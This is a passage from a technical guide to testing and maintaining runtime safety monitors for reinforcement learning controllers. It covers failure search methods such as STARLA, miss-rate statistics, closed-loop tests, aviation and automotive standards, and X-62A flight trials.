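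A tester can also damage the policy, for example by adding small random changes to its weights, reversing its action in some states, or using a copy saved earlier in training. This produces violations with a range of causes. The damage is useful only if it affects the safety property. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about conventional software. It measures how well a set of tests exercises a program with respect to one stated property, because ordinary mutation testing gives little information about a specific requirement. In Cart-Pole, a damaged policy that drops the pole in the middle of the track can show whether the monitor raises false alarms, but not whether it predicts carts leaving the track.

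### STARLA's search for failing episodes

Tests of prediction need real violations, and a good policy produces few. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. Their tool, STARLA, works as follows:

1. Run the agent from random starting states to get a first set of episodes (1,500 in the main experiments).
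2. Score each episode on three measures: its reward, the probability of a violation according to a random forest like SMARLA's, and how strongly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the next best. Low reward, high risk and weak preferences are promising.
3. Take a promising episode, find another that passes through the same abstract state, and swap everything after that point. This gives two new episodes without running the simulator.
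4. Occasionally change one state slightly, such as the cart's position or the pole's angle, and let the agent continue from there.
5. Keep the best episodes and repeat for up to ten generations.
6. Replay the final episodes in the simulator and keep those that the agent can actually carry out and that end in a violation.

The table compares STARLA with random testing at the same number of simulated runs. The first set of episodes may already exist from earlier tests, so the researchers compared the two methods both with and without counting those episodes toward the total.

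| Problem | Simulated runs | Violations: STARLA | Violations: random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, first set free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole, first set counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain-Car, first set free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain-Car, first set counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The gains are statistically significant but modest, and a search was hardly necessary for this agent because it left the track in a third of random runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect agents in real use to fail much less often. A search would then be more useful but harder to start, because training the forest, like training SMARLA's, requires hundreds of unsafe episodes (733 for Cart-Pole).

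### Prior Random Testing

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a much simpler method, Prior Random Testing, which tests difficult starting states first and spreads the tests widely. It needs no Q-values, rewards or recorded failures. The tester only has to specify which starting states are difficult. In Cart-Pole, these are the extremes, where the cart is far from the centre and moving fast.

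The method places each new test as far as possible from earlier ones. Suppose the earlier tests have starting positions of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, while the middle of the widest inner gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The method therefore tries extreme values early. With several variables, it picks a value for one variable at a time, then considers only the earlier tests close to that value. In Mountain-Car, the hardest start is at the bottom of the valley, so a formula maps the ends of the scale to the middle.

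Lin and colleagues chose agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 attempts.

| Problem | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain-Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
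| Humanoid robot | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

Reward-guided methods do badly in Cart-Pole because every successful run earns the same 500 points, so the reward doesn't show which runs came close to failing. In Mountain-Car, runs close to a failure also earn low rewards, and a reward-guided method called MDPFuzz needs the fewest tests to find a failure. Prior Random Testing still finds one sooner, in an average of 2.2 seconds rather than 4.7, because it needs little computation to choose each test.

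Prior Random Testing's advantage on the humanoid is probably smaller than the reported 58% saving in tests. At 112 failures per 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, so its result of 1,261 was partly bad luck. Compared with the expected 893, Prior Random Testing saves about 41%. Its lead over two of the other methods was not statistically significant.

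Collecting the hundreds of failures that a monitor test needs is also harder than finding one. One of the other methods, QD, found many Cart-Pole failures by making small changes to failures it had already found, but it missed a separate group that began with the cart almost still near the left end of the starting range. A test that used only QD's failures would not show whether a monitor can detect that group.

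### How searched failures mislead

Using search to find failures changes which ones a tester sees. Lin and colleagues started the cart up to 0.9 units from the centre, whereas a standard Cart-Pole run starts it within 0.05 units. They also counted a fallen pole as a failure. Their results show where to look for violations of the 2.4-unit rule, but not how often these would occur in use.

Suppose a monitor misses 2% of violations that begin near the edge of the track and 30% of those in which the cart drifts slowly outwards. The numbers are invented. If 80% of the searched violations begin near the edge, the measured miss rate is

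0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

If the proportions of violation types in use are the reverse of those in the test, the real miss rate is 24.4%. The tester should therefore report a separate miss rate for each type of violation and use ordinary runs to estimate how common each type is.

STARLA's replays also sometimes give the agent a false observation. When the agent chooses a different action from the one in the constructed episode, STARLA replaces the agent's observation with the one from that episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by saying that real sensors are imperfect and that the substitutes were similar to the true observations. In Cart-Pole, 94% had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between the four numbers in each observation, the first of which is the cart's position. The states (0.5, 0.1, 0.02, 0.1) and (2.0, 0.4, 0.08, 0.4)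 have a distance of zero, although one cart is close to the centre and the other is close to the edge. Some of these failures may therefore need a sensor error that would never occur, and a monitor that reads Q-values would receive values based on the false observation.

### How many violations are enough

SMARLA caught all 99 violations in its Cart-Pole test, but this doesn't show that it never misses one. The formula for the number of test runs needed to expose a rare violation, turned round, gives the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n violations without a miss:

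m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 99, the result is 3.0%. A convenient approximation is 3/n.

| Violations in the test | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 99 | 0 | 3% |
| 99 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting 299 violations takes about three million ordinary runs. Searching for violations is faster, but the formula then applies only to violations like those the search finds. The formula also requires the violations to be independent, and STARLA's new episodes share long stretches with the episodes they came from, so a hundred of them may contain only a few different failures.

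The rarer violations are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a violation, the monitor catches every one, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. In a million runs, it raises 100 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 safe runs with no alarms.

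### Independent ground truth

The tester needs a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the monitor or its inputs. In a simulator, this is the cart's true position. If the position sensor reads 0.5 units too far left, a cart that runs off the right-hand end at 2.5 appears to be at 2.0. A tester who labels runs from the sensor would count this run as safe and score the monitor as correct for raising no alarm.

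*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* fixed in advance which actions were unsafe and checked a separate log of what the agent had done. One of its two monitors checks the order and timing of events, and the other reads the text and destination of outgoing reports. In one test, a report contained a secret but was labeled as having none. The timing monitor relied on the label and let the report through. The test would have missed this mistake if it had also used the label as the ground truth.

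### Keeping the test runs separate

A learned monitor needs separate runs for training, for setting its threshold and for the final test. The tester should divide the data by whole runs, because neighbouring steps in a run are almost identical. For STARLA's episodes, all descendants of one original episode also belong in the same set, since otherwise a test episode may share its first half with a training episode.

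An engineer who wants to use one monitor for several policies should test it on policies whose runs were not used to train it or choose its threshold. SMARLA would probably do badly in such a test. Its Q-value buckets for Cart-Pole are only 0.11 wide, so if a second policy's Q-values were all 0.5 higher, almost every state would fall into a different bucket, even if the two policies always chose the same actions.

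### When difficulty passes for prediction

A predictor can score well without using any information from the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with agents built on large language models in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor would score well on these runs if it gave every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9.

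Ten failed and ten successful runs give 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor correctly ranks 81 of the 82 pairs whose runs come from different tasks. In the other 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have tied scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't tell which runs within a task will fail.

In general, if a share w of the pairs comes from the same task,

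AUROC over all runs = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC between tasks)

With thousands of tasks, w is tiny. It was 0.025% in the largest collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, which had 80,036 runs. The right-hand column below compares only runs of the same task by the same language model.

| What the predictor reads | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
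| Only how often the task fails | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The run's first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator decide whether to attempt it, but not when to interrupt a run.

In Cart-Pole, the starting state serves as the task. A monitor tested on starts from all over the track could get a high AUROC just by assigning higher risk to carts that start near the edge. To avoid this, the tester can repeat each start many times and compare the safe and unsafe runs from that start. In standard Cart-Pole, a deterministic policy always produces the same run from the same start, so the tester has to add small random pushes.

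The length of a run can also reveal its outcome. One predictor in the study had an AUROC of 0.630 when tested a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.566 when tested at a fixed turn where it had about as much to read. The quarter mark depends on the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends. Tests should instead compare runs at the same fixed step, as matched-time scoring does.

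Among the 17 language models in the study, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. If the same pattern holds for reinforcement learning, a monitor will look better on damaged or half-trained policies than on the finished policy.

### Does the intervention prevent harm?

The prediction tests so far are passive, meaning the run continues after an alarm so the tester can see whether the predicted violation occurs. A closed-loop test connects the alarm to the backup controller and measures what happens to the system.

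A monitor that predicts failures well on recorded runs can still lower an agent's success rate when it intervenes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which this happened because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. Stopping runs early solved more tasks only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

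Replaying records works for an intervention that ends the run, since nothing follows it. A backup controller sends the cart into states that the record doesn't contain, so the tester needs a simulator or the real machine. In a simulator, the best design is to run every start twice with the same random pushes, once with the monitor connected and once without. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

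| | Safe with the monitor | Violation with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violation without the monitor | 88 | 12 |
| Safe without the monitor | 894 | 6 |

The monitor prevented 88 violations, failed to prevent 12 and caused 6. A tester who compared only the totals, 100 without the monitor and 18 with it, would overlook the 6 it caused.

Two further comparisons test whether the predictor is responsible for the improvement in safety. The first uses the backup controller for the whole run, which was about as safe as using the monitor in Xie and colleagues' test of an imitation-trained cruise controller. The second triggers takeovers at random moments, as often as the monitor does. If random takeovers prevent as many violations, the timing of the monitor's alarms does not improve safety.

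### A test plan for Cart-Pole

Suppose a policy lets the cart leave the track in about 10% of 200-step runs, with small random pushes at every step. The monitor checks whether the cart has passed 2.4 units and also has a learned predictor with latched alarms. The tester first triggers the backup controller at different moments in unsafe runs and finds that it needs 40 steps to prevent a violation, so an alarm with fewer steps left counts as a miss. The tests below don't use the training runs or the runs used to set the threshold. The limits are examples, and an engineer should set them according to how serious a violation and an unnecessary takeover would be.

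| Test | Material | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Second program | All 9,330 sequences of up to five readings chosen from −2.5, −2.4, 0, 2.4, 2.5 and "missing" | No unexplained mismatch |
| Mutated specifications | The four mutants above | At least one record reveals each |
| Injected faults | 100 runs per fault | The expected response in every run |
| Prediction on ordinary runs | About 3,000 runs, with 300 violations | At most 3 misses, and at most 18 false alarms in 2,700 safe runs |
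| Prediction on searched failures | 29 independent violations of each type | No misses |
| Repeated starts | 50 starts, 40 runs each | AUROC of at least 0.85 at step 50 between runs from the same start |
| Other policies | 300 violations from each of three newly trained policies | The same limits as for ordinary runs, or approval for the original policy only |
| Closed loop | 3,000 pairs of runs, with and without the monitor | At most 20 of 300 violations remain, and at most 3 of 2,700 safe runs become unsafe |

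Passing the test on ordinary runs shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 3% and the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Catching all 29 violations of a given type shows that the miss rate for that type is below 10%. Meeting the closed-loop limits shows that the monitor prevents more than 90% of violations and causes a violation in fewer than 0.3% of otherwise safe runs.

A good monitor can fail this test by chance. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 35% probability of missing more than 3 of 300 violations. The remedy is to plan for more violations from the start rather than repeat the test until the monitor passes.

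If the monitor passes the prediction tests but fails the closed-loop test, the engineer should check the backup controller first, because the alarms came as early as the plan required. If the engineer changes the threshold after seeing the results, those runs become calibration runs, and the next test needs new runs.

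## Integrating and maintaining a monitor

A monitor that passes the Cart-Pole test plan has been tested with only one policy, one set of sensors and one computer. To use it in a product, engineers have to decide where it runs and what data it reads, then keep it valid as the policy and the machine change.

### Where the monitor runs

The simplest place for a monitor is inside the program that runs the policy, where it can read Q-values with almost no delay. But the monitor stops if that program crashes, and a memory error in either can corrupt the other. Running the monitor as a separate program on the same computer prevents most of this corruption, but the two still compete for processor time. A monitor on a separate small computer between the policy and the motors keeps working when the main computer fails, although the data link adds some delay.

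Sharing parts between a policy and its monitor can cancel most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command in one hour out of 1,000, and the monitor is not working in one hour out of 1,000. If these events are independent, both occur in the same hour once in a million hours. If 5% of the dangerous hours have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a fault in a shared power supply or sensor, both occur about once in 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

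A position check with its own sensor can be independent in this sense, but SMARLA can't, because its Q-values come from the policy's own network and sensors. A product could run SMARLA next to the policy for early warnings and the position check on a separate computer.

Thomas (2024) describes several layers of protection for test flights of learned agents on a real drone. The drone limited the agent's commands to a permitted range and switched the agent off if it exceeded speed or altitude limits. The agent also ran its own copy of these checks and could switch itself off. The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to do so if the flight passed certain abort limits. The drone and the agents came from separate development programmes, so the two sets of checks were less likely to contain the same error.

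### Time and memory

Each step of Gymnasium's Cart-Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so on a real cart the sensors, policy, monitor and motor command would have to share 20 milliseconds. If everything else takes 13 milliseconds, the monitor has 7. SMARLA needs a few milliseconds and might fit, but DEXTER needs up to 117 and would not. Researchers measured both monitors' times on their own computers, and a small onboard processor may be much slower. The slowest calculation, not just the average one, also has to finish within the time available.

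Running the monitor on every fifth step gives it more time but adds up to 80 milliseconds to the wait for the next check.

The memory a monitor needs depends on the property it checks. Checking that a robot never goes 600 steps without charging takes one counter. Checking a limit on the median speed over the last 600 steps takes 600 stored readings, or 2.4 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. A rule about the future can also delay the verdict. If a cart must return to the centre within 50 steps of passing 2.0 units, the monitor may need a full second to detect a violation.

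### When the monitor itself fails

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as safe operation. The usual remedy is to let the policy continue only if the monitor sends a message in every cycle. If a message doesn't arrive, the backup controller takes over.

A single late message can cause an unnecessary takeover by the backup. At 50 messages a second, if one in 10,000 is late, the backup takes over every 200 seconds on average. Waiting for two late messages in a row reduces this to about once in 23 days but shortens the lead time by 20 milliseconds. The 23-day figure assumes that delays are independent, but an overloaded processor often delays several messages together, so engineers should measure the rate on the real computer.

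A monitor can also work correctly but find no acceptable action. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated satellite with limits on its pointing direction, temperature, power and rotation. A filter changes each command as little as possible to satisfy every limit. When the limits conflict, it relaxes the ones that the engineer has marked as less important. Without that ranking, the calculation could fail to produce a command.

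### Tools that generate monitors

Three maintained open-source tools generate temporal-logic monitors from a specification, so engineers don't have to write them by hand. None of the tools produces a learned predictor like SMARLA.

| | RTAMT | Copilot | R2U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input language | Signal temporal logic | Equations over streams of data, written in Haskell | Linear temporal logic with a time limit on each operator |
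| Result | A robustness value | A call to the engineer's own C function when a condition holds | A true or false verdict for each step |
| Platform | Python and C++, including robots that use the ROS software | Any processor with a C compiler | Processors, or FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) |
| Evidence of correctness | Automated tests | A companion tool that can prove the generated C code matches the specification | Proofs of the monitoring algorithms, and tests of the software |

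RTAMT suits simulator work because it can be used from Python, the language of most reinforcement learning code, and its robustness values show how close each run came to a violation. Copilot and R2U2 suit a small onboard computer better because they fix the monitor's memory use in advance. Copilot, which NASA developed, has the strongest evidence of correctness, since its proof covers the generated code. None of this evidence covers errors in the specification or the sensor data.

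### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) applies run-time assurance mainly to drones. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard uses the term "complex function" for any component without conventional safety evidence, such as a trained policy. Everything around that component needs conventional evidence, at a level that depends on the hazards.

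| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check all data for consistency, and check untrusted data for missing or impossible values |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands at any time |
| Switch | Obey only the safety monitor |
| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Use only trusted data, have a command ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its limits |
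| Whole system | Account for all delays from sensor reading to completed recovery, and detect and handle failures of any part |

The designer also has to work out where the system provides protection. This region, its coverage, contains the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work:

coverage = (all conditions the monitors handle) ∩ (all conditions the recovery functions handle)

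If the rover's monitor works at up to 1 metre per second but its backup can stop the rover only on dry floors at up to 0.8 metres per second, the coverage is limited to dry floors at up to 0.8 metres per second. The designer must keep the rover off wet floors, even if the monitor still works there, because they are outside the coverage.

The standard recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and the prevention of rapid switching between controllers. It also recommends against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

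None of the standard's requirements is specific to reinforcement learning. This causes little difficulty for the policy, since the requirements don't depend on how the policy works, but it is a bigger problem for a learned monitor. SMARLA's random forest would need enough evidence to count as trusted, and its Q-values would have to pass a consistency check. A position can be checked against speed and elapsed time, but no physical law determines what a Q-value should be. SMARLA would fit more easily as an extra warning outside the protected system.

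### The road-vehicle standards

For road vehicles, the cause of a danger determines which standard applies. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a crashed monitor computer. It grades hazards from A to D, with D requiring the strongest evidence. It also covers how long a vehicle can tolerate a fault before an accident could follow. Detection and response must fit within that time, much as the lead time must cover the backup's delays and recovery.

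A highway policy that crashes while all its hardware and software work as designed has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers from the limits of a system's intended function and from foreseeable misuse. It directs developers to search for unsafe situations, including unknown ones. Missed collisions like SMARLA's would fall under this standard, and a broken data link between the policy and the monitor under ISO 26262.

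*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. The August 2024 draft includes a chapter on safety during operation, with sections on collecting field data, re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and reapproving the system.

None of the three has requirements written for reinforcement learning. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not focus on the details of specific methods. The draft has a section on deriving requirements for supervised learning and an example safety argument for it, but no equivalent chapter for reinforcement learning. A supervised network's output can be compared with a correct label for each input, whereas a policy usually has no correct label, and whether pushing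 the cart left was safe may depend on the next 50 actions. A developer therefore has to adapt the example to cover properties of whole runs.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

Since December 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62A, one of the aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues considered for their formation test. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights that month against simulated opponents. The total had reached 21 by September 2023, when the campaign ended, according to DefenseScoop. In the final stage, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. These accounts describe the agents as machine learning but don't name the training algorithm, so it isn't clear how many were trained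 with reinforcement learning.

The main monitor was a set of "safety trips" from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip, things still seem to get worse before they slowly improve. The limits therefore need to leave room for recovery.

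The safety pilots had an independent way to disconnect the agent. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says on its page *Autonomy for the World* that the crews also had rules for stopping an exercise, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Aerospace America reports that they never had to take over. Neither reports how often the automatic trips activated or how many activations were unnecessary, so the miss and false-alarm rates remain unknown.

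The software changed much faster than is usual for aircraft. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. They often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting teams update an agent and fly it again within hours. The trips themselves stayed the same, since fixed limits on altitude or acceleration don't depend on the agent's weights and didn't need recalibrating after an update.

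In autumn 2025, student test pilots flew at least five missile-evasion agents in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over at the end of each test or when an agent exceeded the safety parameters. In one test, the agent unexpectedly banked right to turn left and then pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. Aerospace America doesn't report whether this exceeded the safety parameters. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes new monitoring software that assesses how well the agents' performance in flight matches their performance in simulation, but it gives no error rates for the software.

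Tests have continued in 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used live sensor data to make 27 interceptions over eight flights. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April the test school also evaluated improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler doesn't say how well the rules worked.

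### A proved safety filter in flight

The same aircraft has also tested a safety filter that comes with a proof. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used it to supervise a human pilot in September 2024. The filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share is

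λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

where β sets how early the filter intervenes. With β = 0.01 per foot (an invented value), the backup's share is under 1% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero. Giving the backup full control at the boundary keeps the filter from blending two safe commands into an unsafe one.

The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, the pilot requested far more than the permitted 4 g. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. Such an overshoot cannot happen in the simplified model behind the filter. Singletary and colleagues attribute it to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. A strict monitor for "never exceed 4 g" would still count it as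 a violation.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter that supervised a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The simulator was a detailed model of the X-62A that included time delays and was built partly from flight data.

| Test | Controller | Safety system | Setting | Reported errors |
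|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfights, 2023 | Learned agents | Fixed limits and safety pilots | Flight | No pilot takeovers, but no count of automatic trips |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Learned agents | Safety parameters and crew | Flight | None published |
| Safety filter, 2024 | Human pilot | Filter with a proof | Flight | Small overshoots of the g limit |
| SMARLA | Reinforcement learning policies | Learned predictor, with no intervention | Simulation | Missed violations, false alarms and lead times |

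The flights show that fixed limits and a trained pilot can make it practical to test learned agents on a real aircraft. No flight account reports using a learned predictor to trigger a takeover, so the flights aren't evidence that one works outside a simulator. The flights also relied on having a test pilot on board who was ready to take over, which most products lack.

### What expires when something changes

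The X-62A teams could replace an agent overnight, but an engineer would have to rebuild a monitor like SMARLA after each replacement. For example, if an engineer retrains the Cart-Pole policy with a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, an accurate Q-value for a state with 200 good steps ahead rises from about 87 to 127. With a bucket size of 0.11, the state moves from bucket 788 to 1,151. Accurate Q-values could not exceed 100 under the old discount factor, so the random forest was trained on no examples from the new bucket, even though the cart's physical state is the same.

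Retraining with the same settings changes the Q-values less, but the old labelled runs, conformal errors and examples of normal behaviour still no longer apply to the new agent. Fixed limits and recoverable sets remain valid, as does the satellite filter of McQuinn and colleagues, which works with any controller.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, suggests that some updates need only local checks. If a new component meets the same requirements at its interface, the rest of the system may not need verifying again. For a policy, that interface includes its inputs, commands and timing. If SMARLA is attached, the interface also includes the Q-values, and retraining can change what they mean without changing their format.

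The table applies this reasoning to the monitors described so far. "Learned monitor" includes failure predictors, conformal forecasts and out-of-distribution detectors.

| Change | Fixed limit | Learned monitor | Recoverable set or proof | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Keep | Retrain, recalibrate and retest | Keep, but retest takeovers | Replace the test results |
| New sensor | Check units, range and delay | Recalibrate, and retrain if the readings differ | Check the allowance for errors | Replace the sensor evidence |
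| Heavier load or weaker brakes | Keep, unless it includes a stopping distance | Recalibrate, and retrain if accuracy drops | Recalculate | Revise the assumptions about motion |
| New backup controller | Keep | Retest with the new recovery time | Recalculate | Rewrite the part on takeovers |
| New location or weather | Check that it still prevents the accident | Recalibrate, and retrain if accuracy drops | Check every assumption | Write a new argument |
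| Stricter safety limit | Change and retest | Relabel old runs, then retrain | Recalculate | Write a new argument |

The engineer can avoid using an outdated monitor by releasing the policy, monitor, threshold and calibration data as one numbered package. At startup, the monitor compares a checksum of the policy's weights with the one stored in the package and shuts down if they differ.

### Monitoring the assumptions

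A safety argument is a document that connects a claim, such as "the rover does not hit obstacles", with the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Zheng and colleagues propose that monitors check both the safety property and these assumptions during operation. An assumption can fail well before an accident, so detecting the failure leaves more time to respond.

The rover's argument depends on several numbers from its braking calculation:

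| Assumption | Check during operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the rover by at least 1.6 m/s² | Measure the deceleration at every stop | Reduce the top speed, then recalculate the recoverable set |
| Computing takes at most 0.02 seconds | Record the time taken in every cycle | Hand control to the backup |
| Forecast errors stay below the conformal bound in 95% of runs | Compare each forecast with what happened | Recalibrate |
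| The floor is dry | None without a suitable sensor | Keep the rover out of wet areas |

If the measured deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², the rover needs 0.27 metres to stop from full speed instead of 0.20. Reducing its top speed from 0.8 to 0.69 metres per second brings the stopping distance back to 0.20 metres, so the rover can continue working until someone repairs the brakes.

The forecast check needs more data. At a true error rate of 5%, the bound should fail in about 5 of 100 runs. Twelve or more failures would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so 12 is good evidence that the calibration is no longer valid. The rover may still be safe, since, as Zheng and colleagues note, a change in conditions can invalidate a threshold without making operation immediately dangerous. They suggest tightening operating limits first, then blocking individual actions, and handing over to a safe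 controller if necessary.

They acknowledge that some properties can't be monitored, because they depend on hidden states or future events, or take too long to evaluate. The wet floor is an example of a hidden state. They also leave open which changes invalidate which evidence, and they don't test their proposal. For now, a table like the one above relies on engineering judgement.

### What to log

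The log has to let an engineer reconstruct each alarm and collect data for the next version of the monitor. At every step, it should contain:

- the time, the sensor readings and any missing or late data
- the action the policy proposed and the action the machine carried out
- the monitor's verdict or risk estimate, its threshold and its calculation time
- any Q-values or other internal signals that the monitor reads
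- which controller was in charge

The log needs to include the action the policy proposed, so that an engineer can tell whether the policy had already begun to correct itself when the backup took over. It also needs to include the version numbers of the policy, monitor and calibration data, and the outcome of each run, taken from a source independent of the monitor.

For Cart-Pole, nine 4-byte numbers per step come to about 156 megabytes a day. Camera images take far more space, so a robot might keep only the images from the 30 seconds before and after each alarm. It should also save a random sample of complete runs without alarms, because missed violations don't appear in a log that contains only alarms.

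The alarm rate is a useful check on the monitor. If tests showed false alarms in 1% of safe runs and violations are very rare, an operator should expect about 10 alarms in 1,000 runs. Twenty-five alarms would suggest that the policy, the conditions or the monitor has changed. Zero alarms would also be suspicious, because a working monitor would produce that result in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of 1,000 runs.
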